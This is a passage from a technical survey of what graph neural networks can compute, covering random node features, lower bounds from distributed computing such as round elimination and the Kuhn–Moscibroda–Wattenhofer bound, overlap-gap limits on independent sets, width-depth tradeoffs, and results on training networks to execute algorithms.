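Sato and colleagues trained GIN and GCN on 1,000 random graphs, each with 20 nodes of degree 3, and tested them on 1,000 new graphs with either 20 or 100 nodes. The random values came from the 100 numbers 0, 0.01, …, 0.99. The table reports the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

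| Task | Without random values | GIN with random values (20 / 100 nodes) | GCN with random values (20 / 100 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the node on a triangle? | 0.500 | 0.908 / 0.926 | 0.855 / 0.877 |
| What share of its neighbour pairs are joined? | 0.500 | 0.811 / 0.852 | 0.784 / 0.785 |
| Is it in the greedy dominating set? | 0.500 | 0.807 / 0.810 | 0.769 / 0.769 |

The scores of 0.500 follow from the theory, because a network without random values cannot tell nodes of degree 3 apart. With random values, the networks did about as well on graphs five times larger than the training graphs, but they fell well short of the perfect classification that the theory allows for triangles. The last row measures node-by-node agreement with the greedy algorithm. This gives no approximation ratio, because a network can match most of the greedy choices and still leave some nodes undominated.

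With only 100 possible values, repeats are common. In a graph where every node has degree 3, a node has up to 9 others within two steps, and the chance that it shares its value with at least one of them is up to about 9%. Within four steps it has up to 45 others, and the chance is up to about 36%. The proofs allow a much larger set of values than this.

On three standard datasets of molecules and proteins, random values made little difference. For example, GIN's score went from 0.870 to 0.876 on the NCI1 dataset and from 0.946 to 0.949 on MUTAG. In these graphs, the degrees and chemical elements already distinguish most nodes.

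### Estimating the optimum by sampling

Turning a network into a method for estimating solution sizes helps show the limits of random values. Parnas and Ron (2005), in *On Approximating the Minimum Vertex Cover in Sublinear Time*, pick 2/ε² nodes at random, run a constant-round algorithm on the surroundings of each, and multiply the fraction of these nodes that it selects by n. With probability at least 2/3, the result is within εn of the size of the cover that the algorithm would produce on the whole graph. For ε = 0.05, this requires sampling 800 nodes, even in a graph with a billion nodes. Sato and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rGIN. If no constant-time method can estimate the size of an optimal solution within some ratio, then no network with a fixed number of layers can guarantee that ratio, with or without random values.

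For vertex cover, this rules out any ratio below 2 that holds for all degrees. Parnas and Ron (2007) credit the argument to Luca Trevisan in *Approximating the minimum vertex cover in sublinear time*. A pair of graphs that Alon uses for independent sets shows how such a proof can work. In both graphs, every node has degree d and there are no short cycles. The first is bipartite, so n/2 of its n nodes cover all its edges. The second is a random graph with a few edges changed to remove its short cycles. Its largest independent set has at most about 2(ln d)/d · n nodes, so any vertex cover contains almost all the nodes when d is large.

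In both graphs, the neighborhood that a fixed number of layers can reach from any node is the same tree, with independent random values on its nodes. The network therefore selects the same share of nodes on average in both graphs. This share must be at least 1 − 2(log d)/d to cover the second graph, although half the nodes are enough in the first, so the ratio is at least about 2 − 4(log d)/d. That is 1.08 for d = 10, 1.82 for d = 100 and 1.97 for d = 1,000. For small degrees, this argument does not rule out ratios well below 2, such as the ratio near 1 on cycles.

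A similar pair of graphs limits the ratio for dominating set. Alon starts with n/(d + 1) separate stars with d leaves each, and adds edges between the leaves until every node has degree d. The centres form a dominating set. He then removes short cycles by swapping the endpoints of pairs of added edges, which leaves the stars intact. In a random graph of the same degree, the smallest dominating set has about (log d)/d · n nodes. A network cannot distinguish the two graphs, so its ratio is at least about log d. Since H(d + 1) exceeds log d by only a bounded amount, the ratio for rGIN is nearly the best possible for large degrees.

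| Problem | Port numbers only | Random values | Lower limit with random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum vertex cover | 2 | 2 | about 2 − 4(log Δ)/Δ |
| Minimum dominating set | Δ + 1 | H(Δ + 1) + ε | about log Δ for large Δ |
| Maximum matching | none | 1 + ε | 1 |
| Maximum independent set | none | Δ + 1 on average | about Δ/(4 log Δ) |

The limits for independent set and vertex cover come from the same pair of graphs. Alon also gives a constant-time method that estimates the size of the largest independent set within a factor proportional to Δ(log log Δ)/log Δ. The method outputs only this estimate, so it does not give a network a way to select the nodes.

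Estimating the size of a solution can be much easier than finding one. By König's theorem, the smallest vertex cover in a bipartite graph has as many nodes as the largest matching has edges. A network with random values can find a matching within any ratio above 1, so sampling gives a close estimate of the size of the smallest cover. But Göös and Suomela proved that, for some constant δ > 0, any randomised algorithm that finds a cover within a factor of 1 + δ needs a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to log n. This holds even if Δ = 3 and the nodes start with a proper 2-colouring.

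In *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) study networks that predict only the value of an optimum, such as the share of nodes in a largest independent set. They show that a network with fixed weights and random starting values can compute the quantities needed for this on graphs of bounded treewidth, which have a tree-like structure. They also use graphs without short cycles to prove that the number of layers must in general grow at least as fast as log n.

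### Independent sets in sparse random graphs

The limits so far come from unfavourable graphs, but independent set also has a limit on typical graphs. For large d, the largest independent set in a random d-regular graph with n nodes has about 2n(log d)/d nodes. A simple greedy algorithm finds an independent set about half that size, and so can a local algorithm.

Rahman and Virág (2014), in *Local algorithms for independent sets are half-optimal*, describe one such local algorithm, which Lauer and Wormald developed. In each round, every remaining node selects itself with a small probability, and the selected nodes and their neighbours then drop out. At the end, the algorithm discards any selected nodes that are neighbours. As the probability gets smaller and the number of rounds grows, the share of nodes in the set approaches

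(1 − (d − 1)^(−2/(d − 2))) / 2

which is about 21% for d = 10 and 4.5% for d = 100.

Hatami, Lovász and Szegedy conjectured that local algorithms with random values could come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 2u for independent sets. Gamarnik and Sudan (2013) refuted this in *Limits of local algorithms over sparse random graphs*, using an argument about how much two large independent sets can overlap. The corresponding statement for matchings is true.

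Consider two independent sets of size (1 + β)u that have (1 + z)u nodes in common. For large d, the average number of such pairs in a random graph is roughly

exp( n · (log² d)/d · (1/2 − β² + z²/2) )

If the last bracket is negative, this number falls towards 0 as n grows, so the graph almost certainly contains no such pair. For β = 0.9, the bracket is negative when z is between about −0.79 and 0.79. Two independent sets of size 1.9u therefore share either fewer than about 0.21u nodes or more than about 1.79u. Later work named this the overlap gap property.

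Suppose a local algorithm could find independent sets of size 1.9u. We run it twice on the same graph, and in the second run each node keeps its random value with probability p and otherwise draws a new one. If p = 1, the two sets are identical and share 1.9u nodes. If p = 0, the runs are independent, and for large d the two sets share only a tiny fraction of u nodes. If the algorithm looks r steps away, a node's output depends on fewer than dʳ⁺¹ values, so a small change in p changes the average overlap only slightly. As p goes from 0 to 1, the overlap must therefore pass through every size in between, including u. But no two independent sets of this size share u nodes, so the algorithm cannot exist.

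With pairs of sets, the argument works for any size above (1 + 1/√2)u, or about 85% of the maximum. Rahman and Virág extend it to larger collections of sets, which they produce by redrawing the same group of values several times. Using three sets lowers the limit from about 1.71u to 1.58u, and larger collections bring it down to u. For large d, local algorithms can therefore find independent sets of half the maximum size, but no larger. The same holds for random graphs with a large average degree in which each pair of nodes is joined independently with the same small probability. Gamarnik and Sudan note that if the average degree is at most e (about 2.72), a constant number of rounds of belief propagation, a message-passing method, is nearly optimal.

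### What the limit means for graph networks

*Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (Gamarnik, 2023) applies the result to graph networks. On random graphs of large degree, a network with any fixed number of layers finds an independent set at most about half the size of the largest one, whatever its vector length and update functions. Gamarnik was responding to a proposal to solve such problems with graph networks by Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, who had tested two-layer networks. Since a greedy algorithm already reaches half, he concludes that graph networks can improve on it very little.

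Gamarnik's theorem allows each node its own update function, but these functions must not depend on distant parts of the graph. Otherwise, each function could contain the correct output for its node. A method that trains separate values for each node on the graph it is solving could bring in information about distant parts of the graph, so the theorem does not automatically cover it.

The number of layers may depend on the degree, but it has to stay fixed as n grows. The proof relies on this to treat the surroundings of almost all nodes as trees, to treat distant outputs as independent, and to bound the effect of a change in p. For d = 10, each node's output in a two-layer network depends on at most 101 nodes, a tiny part of a million-node graph. With six layers, it can depend on up to about 660,000 nodes, so the theorem gives little information about a six-layer network on that graph.

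The degree also has to be large, and it is not known whether graphs with a degree as small as 5 have an overlap gap. For fixed degrees, a greedy method that uses the current degrees does better than the simple one, and Gamarnik leaves open whether a graph network could do better still.

Other problems on random graphs have no known overlap gap. One is maximum cut, where the aim is to divide the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. If maximum cut has no overlap gap, as conjectured, message-passing algorithms come close to the optimum on random graphs of large degree. The gap does appear when each "edge" joins four nodes, or any larger even number, and Gamarnik proves that graph networks with a fixed number of layers then fall short of the optimum.

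*Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) traces the idea of an overlap gap to the observation that solutions of hard random problems often form clusters. Clustering was a possible explanation for why algorithms get stuck, but the proof that they must get stuck comes from the overlap gap.

Research in 2025 extended such barriers to online algorithms, which must decide about each node before they see the next. *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) points out that a small change in an online algorithm's input can change its output drastically, so the overlap need not change gradually and the proof needs a different argument. A graph network with a fixed number of layers does not have this instability, because changing the value at one node affects only the outputs within a fixed distance of that node. An overlap gap does not rule out every efficient algorithm.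 *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) gives the example of the shortest path problem, where linear programming may succeed despite the gap.

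## How many layers are needed, and what if degrees are unbounded?

So far, the number of layers has mostly stayed fixed as the graph grows. If it can grow too, identifiers make many otherwise impossible problems solvable. On graphs of bounded degree, some of these problems need only a handful of layers for any graph a computer could store, while others need a number of layers proportional to the number of nodes. If degrees are unbounded, even approximating minimum vertex cover within a constant factor takes more layers as the maximum degree rises.

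### Three colours on a cycle

Linial proved that a proper colouring of an n-node cycle with three colours takes a number of rounds at least proportional to log\* n, even with unique identifiers. This function, the number of times one must take the logarithm to get from n down to 1, grows extremely slowly:

| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log\* n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

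The last value of n has 19,729 digits.

Cole and Vishkin's bit technique, which the vertex cover algorithm without port numbers applies to edges, achieves this number of rounds. Suppose each node starts with a 64-bit identifier as its colour and knows which neighbour comes next clockwise. In each round, a node's new colour is the position and value of one bit in which its old colour differs from the next node's. There are 64 positions and two values, so at most 128 colours remain after one round. These take 7 bits, so the next three rounds leave 14, 8 and then 6 colours. Three more rounds remove colours 6, 5 and 4 one at a time, because a node always has a free colour among the first three. Seven rounds are therefore enough for any cycle with 64-bit identifiers.

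A short argument proves that no fixed number of rounds is enough for all cycles. Suppose a t-round algorithm colours every n-node cycle with three colours. A node's colour then depends on k = 2t + 1 identifiers, those of the nodes within t steps. Consider only stretches where the identifiers increase clockwise, and let A(x₁, …, xₖ) be the colour of the middle node. Two neighbours have different colours, so

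A(x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ A(x₂, …, xₖ₊₁)

for any increasing identifiers. Now drop the last identifier, and let B(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) be the set of all colours that A can produce when we add some larger xₖ. B also gives neighbours different values. If B(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) and B(x₂, …, xₖ) were equal, the colour A(x₁, …, xₖ) would belong to both. Some xₖ₊₁ would then make A(x₂, …, xₖ₊₁) the same colour, which is impossible. Three colours have 2³ = 8 possible sets, so B is a colouring with at most 8 colours that depends on one identifier fewer.

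For t = 1, two such steps reduce the three identifiers to one and raise the number of colours from 3 to 8 and then to 256. A colouring that depends on a single identifier must give all n identifiers different colours, so n is at most 256, and one round is too few for cycles with more than 256 nodes. For two rounds, the same argument gives a limit of 2^(2^256) nodes, and every further round adds two levels of exponents.

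Even with node identifiers, a graph network with a fixed number of layers cannot colour every cycle with three colours, but a few layers are enough for cycles of realistic size. Without identifiers, no number of layers is enough on a symmetric cycle.

### Problems that take many more layers

Colouring an even cycle with only two colours takes a number of rounds proportional to the cycle's length. Rozhoň considers two opposite nodes on an even cycle of n nodes. In fewer than n/4 rounds, no third node can send a message to both, so the two nodes cannot determine whether the distance between them is odd or even. But their colours must match if the distance is even and differ if it is odd. A network would therefore need at least 250 layers to two-colour a cycle of 1,000 nodes.

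Some problems lie between these extremes. In a sinkless orientation, every edge has a direction and every node of degree at least 3 has at least one outgoing edge. A program with access to the whole graph can easily find one. For example, if a connected graph contains a cycle, it can direct the edges around the cycle and point all other edges towards it. But Balliu, Kuhn and colleagues (2021) give a short proof that a deterministic algorithm with identifiers needs a number of rounds at least proportional to log n, even if no node has degree greater than 5.

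Their proof also removes one round at a time. It uses a bipartite graph with only long cycles, in which every node has degree 5. The nodes are given this graph and its identifiers in advance, but not which of its edges are present in the input. Suppose the black nodes can compute valid directions in T rounds. After T − 1 rounds, a white node can list every direction that each black neighbour might still give their shared edge, depending on the edges the white node has not yet seen. At least one neighbour must direct the shared edge away from the white node in every case. Otherwise, all the neighbours could direct their edges toward the white node at once, because the unseen parts of the graph beyond different neighbours do not overlap, and the white node would have no outgoing edge. The white nodes can therefore compute valid directions in T − 1 rounds. Repeating this step leads to an algorithm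 with no communication, which cannot exist.

This way of proving lower bounds is called round elimination. In *Towards Fully Automatic Distributed Lower Bounds*, Balliu, Brandt and colleagues (2024) note that the classic proofs of the log\* n bound fit the same pattern. They also cite a theorem of Chang, Kopelowitz and Pettie about problems whose solutions nodes can check locally. When degrees are bounded, solving such a problem deterministically takes either at most a constant times log\* n rounds or at least a constant times log n rounds. For such a problem, a deterministic network with identifiers therefore needs either almost no extra depth as the graph grows or a depth that grows at least logarithmically.

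### Vertex cover without a degree bound

For each fixed Δ, a graph network can guarantee a ratio of 2 for vertex cover, but the number of layers in the known algorithms increases with Δ. Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer (2010), in *Local Computation*, proved that some increase is unavoidable, even for much worse ratios. For every k, there are graphs on which every k-round algorithm has a ratio at least proportional to

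Δ^(1/(k + 1)) / k

In terms of the number of nodes, the bound is n^(c/k²)/k for some constant c > 0. Both bounds hold with unique identifiers, random bits and messages of unlimited length. In this model, a node still does not know its neighbours' degrees after the first round, so an L-layer graph neural network with degrees as input features corresponds to k = L + 1.

A graph with four groups of nodes illustrates the case k = 1:

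| Group | Number of nodes | Neighbours of each node | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 in B and 10 in C | 11 |
| B | 100 | 10 in A and 1 in D | 11 |
| C | 100 | 100 in A | 100 |
| D | 10 | 10 in B | 10 |

The 200 nodes of B and C cover every edge. After one round, however, nodes in A and B have the same kind of information, which is that they have 11 neighbours with certain identifiers. If the identifiers are random, both therefore join the cover with the same probability p. Every edge between A and B needs at least one endpoint in the cover, so 2p ≥ 1. On average, the algorithm then selects at least half of the nodes in A and B, which is 550 nodes, or 2.75 times as many as necessary. If we replace the 10 with a larger number δ, the ratio becomes at least (δ + 1)/4. The maximum degree Δ is δ², so the ratio grows at least in proportion to √Δ.

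A second round would separate the two groups, since only the nodes of A have neighbours of degree 100. For larger k, the construction adds more groups so that A and B still have the same surroundings after k rounds, and it avoids short cycles. *A Breezing Proof of the KMW Bound* (2020) completes the argument in the same way. On average, the algorithm has to select at least half of A, although the nodes outside A already form a cover. Hiding the difference for more rounds requires higher degrees, so the bound for a given Δ gets weaker as k increases.

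Guaranteeing a constant approximation ratio therefore requires at least on the order of log Δ / log log Δ rounds, and also at least on the order of √(log n / log log n) rounds on the worst graphs of n nodes. No fixed number of layers can guarantee any constant ratio on graphs of all degrees, with or without random node features.

The same bounds hold for dominating set and matching. For dominating set, take any graph without isolated nodes and add, for each edge, a new node joined to both endpoints. Any vertex cover of the original graph dominates the new graph. Conversely, we can replace each added node in a dominating set with one of its two neighbours without leaving any node undominated, and the result is a vertex cover of the original graph. The smallest dominating set of the new graph is therefore the same size as the smallest vertex cover of the original. The original nodes can simulate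 the added ones, so a local algorithm for dominating set would give an equally good one for vertex cover.

### A nearly matching algorithm

The lower bound for constant ratios is tight. Bar-Yehuda, Censor-Hillel and Schwartzman (2016), in *A Distributed (2+ε)-Approximation for Vertex Cover in O(logΔ/ε loglogΔ) Rounds*, give an algorithm with a ratio of 2 + ε that does not use identifiers. Like the algorithms with a ratio of 2, it builds an edge packing, but a node can join the cover before it is saturated, once at most a share ε′ = ε/(2 + ε) of its capacity remains. By the usual duality argument, the ratio is then at most 2/(1 − ε′) = 2 + ε.

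Each node divides its remaining capacity into two parts. The "vault" holds the share ε′ and the "bank" holds the rest. In each iteration, a node divides the amount in its vault equally into requests to its remaining neighbours. It answers their requests one at a time from its bank, granting as much of each as the bank still holds. Each granted amount is added to the edge and subtracted from both endpoints' capacities. This separation keeps a node from exceeding its capacity even though it makes and answers requests at the same time.

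On a star with ten leaves and ε = 1, for example, each node has 1/3 in its vault and 2/3 in its bank. The centre requests 1/30 from each leaf and receives it, which empties the centre's vault. Each leaf requests 1/3 from the centre, which can grant two requests in full before its bank is empty. The centre joins the cover, while every leaf keeps well over a third of its capacity and stays out, so one iteration finds the smallest cover.

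In general, a neighbour that cannot grant a request in full has emptied its bank, so it joins the cover and settles the shared edge. Choose a number K > 1. In any iteration, one of two things happens to a node of initial degree d that has not finished:

- At least a share 1/K of its remaining neighbours grant its requests in full. Its capacity then falls by at least ε′/K, which can happen at most K/ε′ times.
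- Fewer neighbours do so, and the number of remaining neighbours falls by a factor of at least K. This can happen at most log d / log K times.

Setting K = log d / log log d gives the stated number of rounds. With d = 65,536 and logarithms to base 2, K is 4. For a ratio of 2.1, ε′ is 1/21, so a node finishes within 84 + 8 = 92 iterations of a few rounds each. The 2009 algorithm with a ratio of exactly 2 takes Δ² + 2Δ rounds, or over four billion at this degree.

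An earlier draft by Kuhn and colleagues stated a lower bound proportional to log Δ, which this algorithm contradicted. Bar-Yehuda and colleagues found the error in the proof, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the correction.

### The cost of exact saturation

Finding a maximal edge packing, where every edge has a saturated endpoint, takes far longer. *Linear-in-Δ Lower Bounds in the LOCAL Model* proves that this takes a number of rounds at least proportional to Δ, even when nodes have identifiers. The faster algorithm of Åstrand and Suomela is therefore optimal for this task, up to a constant factor. By contrast, finding a packing whose total weight is within a fraction ε of the maximum takes a number of rounds at most proportional to (log Δ)/ε.

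The proof starts with a single node that has Δ loops, a compact description of larger graphs in which all nodes look alike. The weights at this node must add up to 1, because otherwise two neighbours in the larger graph would both be unsaturated. If we remove a loop with a positive weight, the remaining weights must again add up to 1, so an algorithm must give at least one remaining loop a different weight in the two graphs. The proof then repeatedly combines copies of the two graphs into a new pair in which the outputs still differ, but the cause is one edge further away. Each repetition uses up one loop at every node, so the proof can do this Δ − 2 times. A further argument extends the result to nodes with identifiers.

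Maximal matching and maximal independent set depend on the degree in a similar way. Balliu and colleagues report that deterministic algorithms with identifiers need a number of rounds at least proportional to the smaller of Δ and log n / log Δ, which is Δ on sufficiently large graphs. A graph network on a social network with high-degree nodes therefore needs far fewer layers to reach an approximation ratio slightly above 2 than to find an exactly maximal packing or matching.

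### Limiting the length of the vectors

All the lower bounds so far allow messages of any length, but a real network's vectors have a fixed width. Loukas examines both cases. A graph network is equivalent to the LOCAL model if each node has a unique identifier, the layers can compute any function a computer can, and the vectors are wide enough. Such a network with at least as many layers as the diameter of a connected graph can compute anything computable about that graph, because every node can collect a complete map of it.

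If a vector has w entries of p bits each, a layer sends at most wp bits along an edge in each direction. A graph network of width w is therefore no stronger than a distributed algorithm with wp-bit messages. The usual precision p is about log n bits, so networks of constant width correspond to the CONGEST model, which limits messages to about that length. Loukas uses this to convert lower bounds on CONGEST rounds into lower bounds on a combination of depth and width, usually their product.

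Detecting a cycle of length 5 is a useful example. With unlimited width and identifiers, three layers are enough, since a node on such a cycle learns all five of its edges in three rounds. To find a limit for networks of depth d and width w, consider this graph:

- The left half contains two sets of N nodes each, U and V, with any selection of the N² possible edges between them.
- The right half contains copies of U and V, again with any selection of edges between them.
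- An edge joins each node of V to its copy. A path through one extra node joins each node of U to its copy.

If nodes u and v have an edge on the left and their copies have an edge on the right, these two edges form a 5-cycle with the connections between the halves. There are no other 5-cycles, because cycles within one half have even length and all other cycles through both halves have at least six edges.

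The network therefore has to determine whether two lists of N² bits, one in each half, both have a 1 in the same position. By a standard theorem of communication complexity, the two halves must exchange at least N² bits for this in the worst case. Only 2N connections link the halves, so a layer carries at most 4Nwp bits between them. The graph has n = 5N nodes, which gives

d · w ≥ N/(4p) = n/(20p)

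up to a single bit for combining the answers. For a million nodes and 32-bit numbers, the product of depth and width must be at least 1,563, so a network of width 64 needs at least 25 layers. For 10,000 nodes, the product only has to reach 16, which almost any network in use exceeds.

This bound relies on high degrees. If Δ = 4, at most 52 other nodes lie within three steps of any node, so a node can store their identifiers and edges in a vector whose length does not depend on n, provided each entry can hold one identifier.

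For exact minimum vertex cover and maximum independent set, Loukas proves a much stronger bound. If the width is constant, the depth must be at least proportional to n²/log² n, because the hard graphs have two halves that can each contain about n² bits of relevant information, but only about log n edges connect them. For a thousand nodes, n²/log² n is about 10,000, before the constant factor. Approximation is far easier. Bar-Yehuda and colleagues adapt their algorithm to messages of about log n bits, if the node costs also fit in that length. Each node sends its number of remaining neighbours, from which the receiver can calculate the request, and answers requests with a short code.

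### Is unlimited computation a reasonable assumption?

Cui, Wei and Su (2024), in *Rethinking the Expressiveness of GNNs*, argue that limiting message size alone leaves the model unrealistic. They prove that CONGEST algorithms can solve every NP-complete decision problem on unweighted graphs with m edges in O(m) rounds. All nodes forward their edges to one node, which solves the problem on the whole graph by exhaustive search and sends out the answer. The search counts as a single step, however long it takes. A graph neural network would have to perform this search in the update function of a single layer.

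Their second objection concerns preprocessing. For example, some networks receive the distances between all pairs of nodes as features to determine whether a graph is biconnected, meaning that it stays connected if any one node is removed. An ordinary algorithm by Tarjan can do this in time proportional to m, while calculating all the distances can take about n times as long on sparse graphs. Some features even contain the answer. If each edge is a one-ohm resistor, removing an edge disconnects its endpoints exactly when the resistance between them is 1 ohm. Approximate resistances take less time to compute, but they may not be accurate enough. The resistance between neighbours is 1 ohm on a path of 1,000 nodes and 0.999 ohms on a cycle of 1,000 nodes, where removing an edge disconnects nothing.

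Cui and colleagues propose a model called RL-CONGEST (resource-limited CONGEST). In this model, one specifies which problems each node can solve between rounds, for example those solvable in polynomial time, and separately states how much computation preprocessing and any final readout require.

They also calculate what one round of colour refinement costs when the degree is unbounded. The new colour of a node records the colours of all its neighbours, which may be a list of almost n entries. To replace these lists by short names, distant nodes have to agree on the same name for equal lists. A network of width w and diameter D needs a depth at least proportional to

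D + m/(w log n)

provided that it never makes an error and that w is small compared with n/log n. If we add one node joined to all the others, the product of depth and width only has to be proportional to Δ.

Colour refinement takes far fewer bits if the network can accept a small risk of error than if it must always be right. Suppose all nodes share one random number x, and each node multiplies together the differences between x and its neighbours' colours, keeping only the remainder on division by a large prime. Equal multisets of colours always give equal results, and different ones rarely do. With a prime of about n⁴, the chance that any two different multisets in the graph give the same result is at most about 1/n, and each result is only about 4 log n bits long.

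As Loukas had already pointed out, assuming unlimited computation does not weaken an impossibility result. The lower bound of Cui and colleagues for colour refinement also holds whatever the nodes can compute. The objection does weaken the universality theorem, where the layers may have to perform most of the computation. Other positive results must be checked individually. The 2009 vertex cover algorithm applies a few logical rules in each round, and the algorithm of Bar-Yehuda and colleagues needs only basic arithmetic and comparisons, so both remain valid in a model with limited computation. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* avoids the objection by bounding each node's memory and messages.

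The objection to preprocessing applies less to a weak 2-colouring, because breadth-first search computes one in about the time it takes to pass one message along every edge.

### Small networks for linear programs

Graph neural networks can handle packing and covering linear programs with layers that use only simple operations. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. For example, fractional vertex cover gives each node v a number x(v) ≥ 0 and minimises the sum of these numbers, subject to x(u) + x(v) ≥ 1 for every edge uv. This is a covering program because all its coefficients are non-negative and its constraints set minimum values. Its dual is a packing program that maximises the total weight of an edge packing.

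We can represent any such program to a graph network as a bipartite graph, with a node for each variable, a node for each constraint, and an edge between a variable and each constraint it appears in. Kuhn and colleagues give a distributed algorithm for this graph that achieves a ratio of n^(c/k) in k rounds, for some constant c. To reach a ratio of 1 + ε, it needs at most a constant times (log n)/ε rounds.

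A network can convert the fractional solutions into sets of nodes:

- **Vertex cover.** Each node with x(v) ≥ 1/2 joins the cover. Every edge has such an endpoint, and the cover has at most twice as many nodes as the sum of the x(v), so the ratio is at most 2(1 + ε).
- **Dominating set.** Here the values of a node and its neighbours add up to at least 1. Each node joins with probability x(v)·ln(Δ + 1), or 1 if this is larger. A node then remains undominated with probability at most 1/(Δ + 1), and all undominated nodes join too. They add at most n/(Δ + 1) nodes on average, which is no more than the size of the smallest dominating set. The ratio is therefore at most (1 + ε)·ln(Δ + 1) + 1 on average.

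In 2024, Li and colleagues proved that graph networks of constant width can approximately solve packing and covering linear programs, using a depth of at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the program's size. The layers simulate a form of gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. The depth cannot be constant, because the lower bounds of Kuhn and colleagues also apply to linear programs. Achieving a constant approximation ratio on the worst programs of size n takes at least about √(log n / log log n) layers.

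## Does training find these algorithms?

The theorems about graph networks show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples. It can produce weights that fit the examples without carrying out the intended algorithm. Training found a rule for selecting one leaf of a star, and with random features it came fairly close to recognising triangles, but both tasks need only a few layers. For longer algorithms, training works best when the examples show the algorithm's individual steps.

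### Why solved graphs make poor examples

The obvious training labels for vertex cover, exact solutions to many small graphs, cause a problem when a graph has several optimal solutions. On the four-node graph, a solver might return {a, b}, so b has label 1 and c has label 0. A multiset network gives b and c the same output p. The usual loss for these two nodes is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 1/2, so training pushes p toward 1/2, which doesn't indicate whether either node belongs in the cover. Port numbers let a network give b and c different outputs, but the solver's choice between them need not depend on the port numbers.

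Networks trained this way also tend to do worse on larger graphs. In *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, He and Vitercik (2025) trained GIN on optimal vertex covers of 1,000 random graphs with 16 weighted nodes each. The total weight of GIN's covers was on average 1.3% lower than that of a classical approximation algorithm's covers on new 16-node graphs, but 11.6% higher on 1,024-node graphs. Higher degrees may explain part of the decline, because the largest degree in graphs of this kind grows with the number of nodes.

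### Training on single instructions

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* trains on individual instructions, with no graphs in the training data. Each node stores a vector of bits, divided into small blocks. An instruction has the form "if this block contains these bits, set those bits in the next vector". All instructions that match a node's current vector apply at once, and a bit becomes 1 if any of them sets it. Each training example pairs one instruction with its result.

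Suppose two neighbouring nodes each hold one bit and need to find out whether both bits are 1. The nodes have labels 1 and 2, and each has two message slots. In the first step, an instruction copies each node's bit into the slot that matches its label. The network then adds each node's slots to its neighbour's, slot by slot, so both nodes now hold both bits. In the second step, another instruction sets a result bit if both slots contain 1.

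Many two-layer perceptrons learn the same instructions, each from different random starting weights. When the network runs on a graph, every node averages the perceptrons' outputs, and a step function turns each average into 0 or 1. The node keeps its working bits and exchanges its message bits with its neighbours. The same trained perceptrons then carry out the next step.

The proof that this works assumes infinitely wide perceptrons. In that limit, neural tangent kernel theory gives the exact distribution of a trained perceptron's output for any input. The distribution is normal, and its mean is a weighted sum of the results in the training examples. Because the input encoding gives each instruction its own coordinate, matching instructions have positive weights and the others have smaller negative weights. The mean therefore has the right sign for every bit, as long as not too many instructions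 write to the same bit. Averaging K perceptrons divides the variance by K, so with enough of them the average almost certainly has the right sign too.

A message can be lost when too many instructions write to one bit. In an experiment on star graphs, the centre had to store a one-bit message from one of its leaves, and each message slot had its own instruction for setting the centre's bit. On stars with nine or more nodes, the negative contributions of the instructions that did not match outweighed the positive contribution of the one that did, so the centre failed to store the message. Giving each slot its own auxiliary bit and passing the signal along a chain of these bits fixes the problem, because only a few instructions then write to any one bit. However, the chain takes more steps.

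The step function prevents small errors from building up over many steps. The paper tested this on complete graphs with 3 to 15 nodes, in which all nodes but one start with a three-bit message that the remaining node has to receive. The full design worked at every size. Without the step function, accuracy fell as the graphs grew. The same happened when the network applied the step function only after summing the neighbours' outputs, because negative values from some neighbours could then cancel a bit sent by another. Removing the input encoding also lowered accuracy.

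### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem applies to any algorithm in the LOCAL model if the maximum degree Δ, the messages and each node's memory are bounded. For every such algorithm, there is a set of instructions from which the perceptrons learn to execute it without error, with probability as close to 1 as we like. The number of training examples grows linearly with the size of the messages and node states, and quadratically with Δ. The number of perceptrons grows as a power of Δ but logarithmically with the numbers of nodes and rounds.

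One round of the algorithm takes many layers, because a single layer can carry out only very simple instructions. In the proof, each node simulates a Turing machine, a basic model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. If the machine needs τ steps per round, an algorithm with L rounds takes (τ + 4)L layers. The 2009 vertex cover algorithm takes 15 rounds when Δ = 3, so if each round required 1,000 machine steps, the network would need 15,060 layers. This number does not depend on the size of the graph.

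The training examples contain the algorithm, since someone has to write it out as instructions first. The theorem therefore shows that training can teach a network to execute a known algorithm, but not that it can discover one. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 result by Nerem and colleagues about the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. They trained on specially chosen graphs, with a penalty favouring sparse weights, and proved that any network with low enough error must implement the algorithm and so work on larger graphs. However, they did not prove that gradient descent reaches such a low error.

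The method also gives nodes more information than they have in an anonymous network. Every node needs a label that no other node within two steps shares, so that its neighbours' messages go into different slots. A program can assign these labels greedily using Δ² + 1 values, which is 17 for molecules. The labels are also a proper colouring, so they break symmetry. On a six-cycle with labels 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, the two nodes with label 1 form a maximal independent set. No anonymous network can find such a set on a symmetric six-cycle. The guarantee applies to networks that start with a colouring, so it does not conflict with the impossibility results for networks without one.

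If an algorithm needs identifiers that are unique in the whole graph, the bounded memory also limits the size of the graph. For instance, 20-bit identifiers allow at most about a million nodes. Algorithms that need only the local labels can run on graphs of any size.

### Experiments with trained ensembles

Real perceptrons have finite width, and the number of perceptrons required can be very large. The paper therefore reports training only for message flooding, which passes a message on until every node has received it. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy reached 100% once the ensemble of perceptrons was large enough. Longer messages and higher degrees required more perceptrons. Higher degrees also required more perceptrons on random graphs with 5 to 20 nodes and a maximum degree of up to 3.

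The theoretical bound requires thousands of perceptrons even when the message length or the maximum degree is below 10. The trained ensembles needed far fewer, probably because the bound adds the failure probabilities of all steps as if no two steps could fail together.

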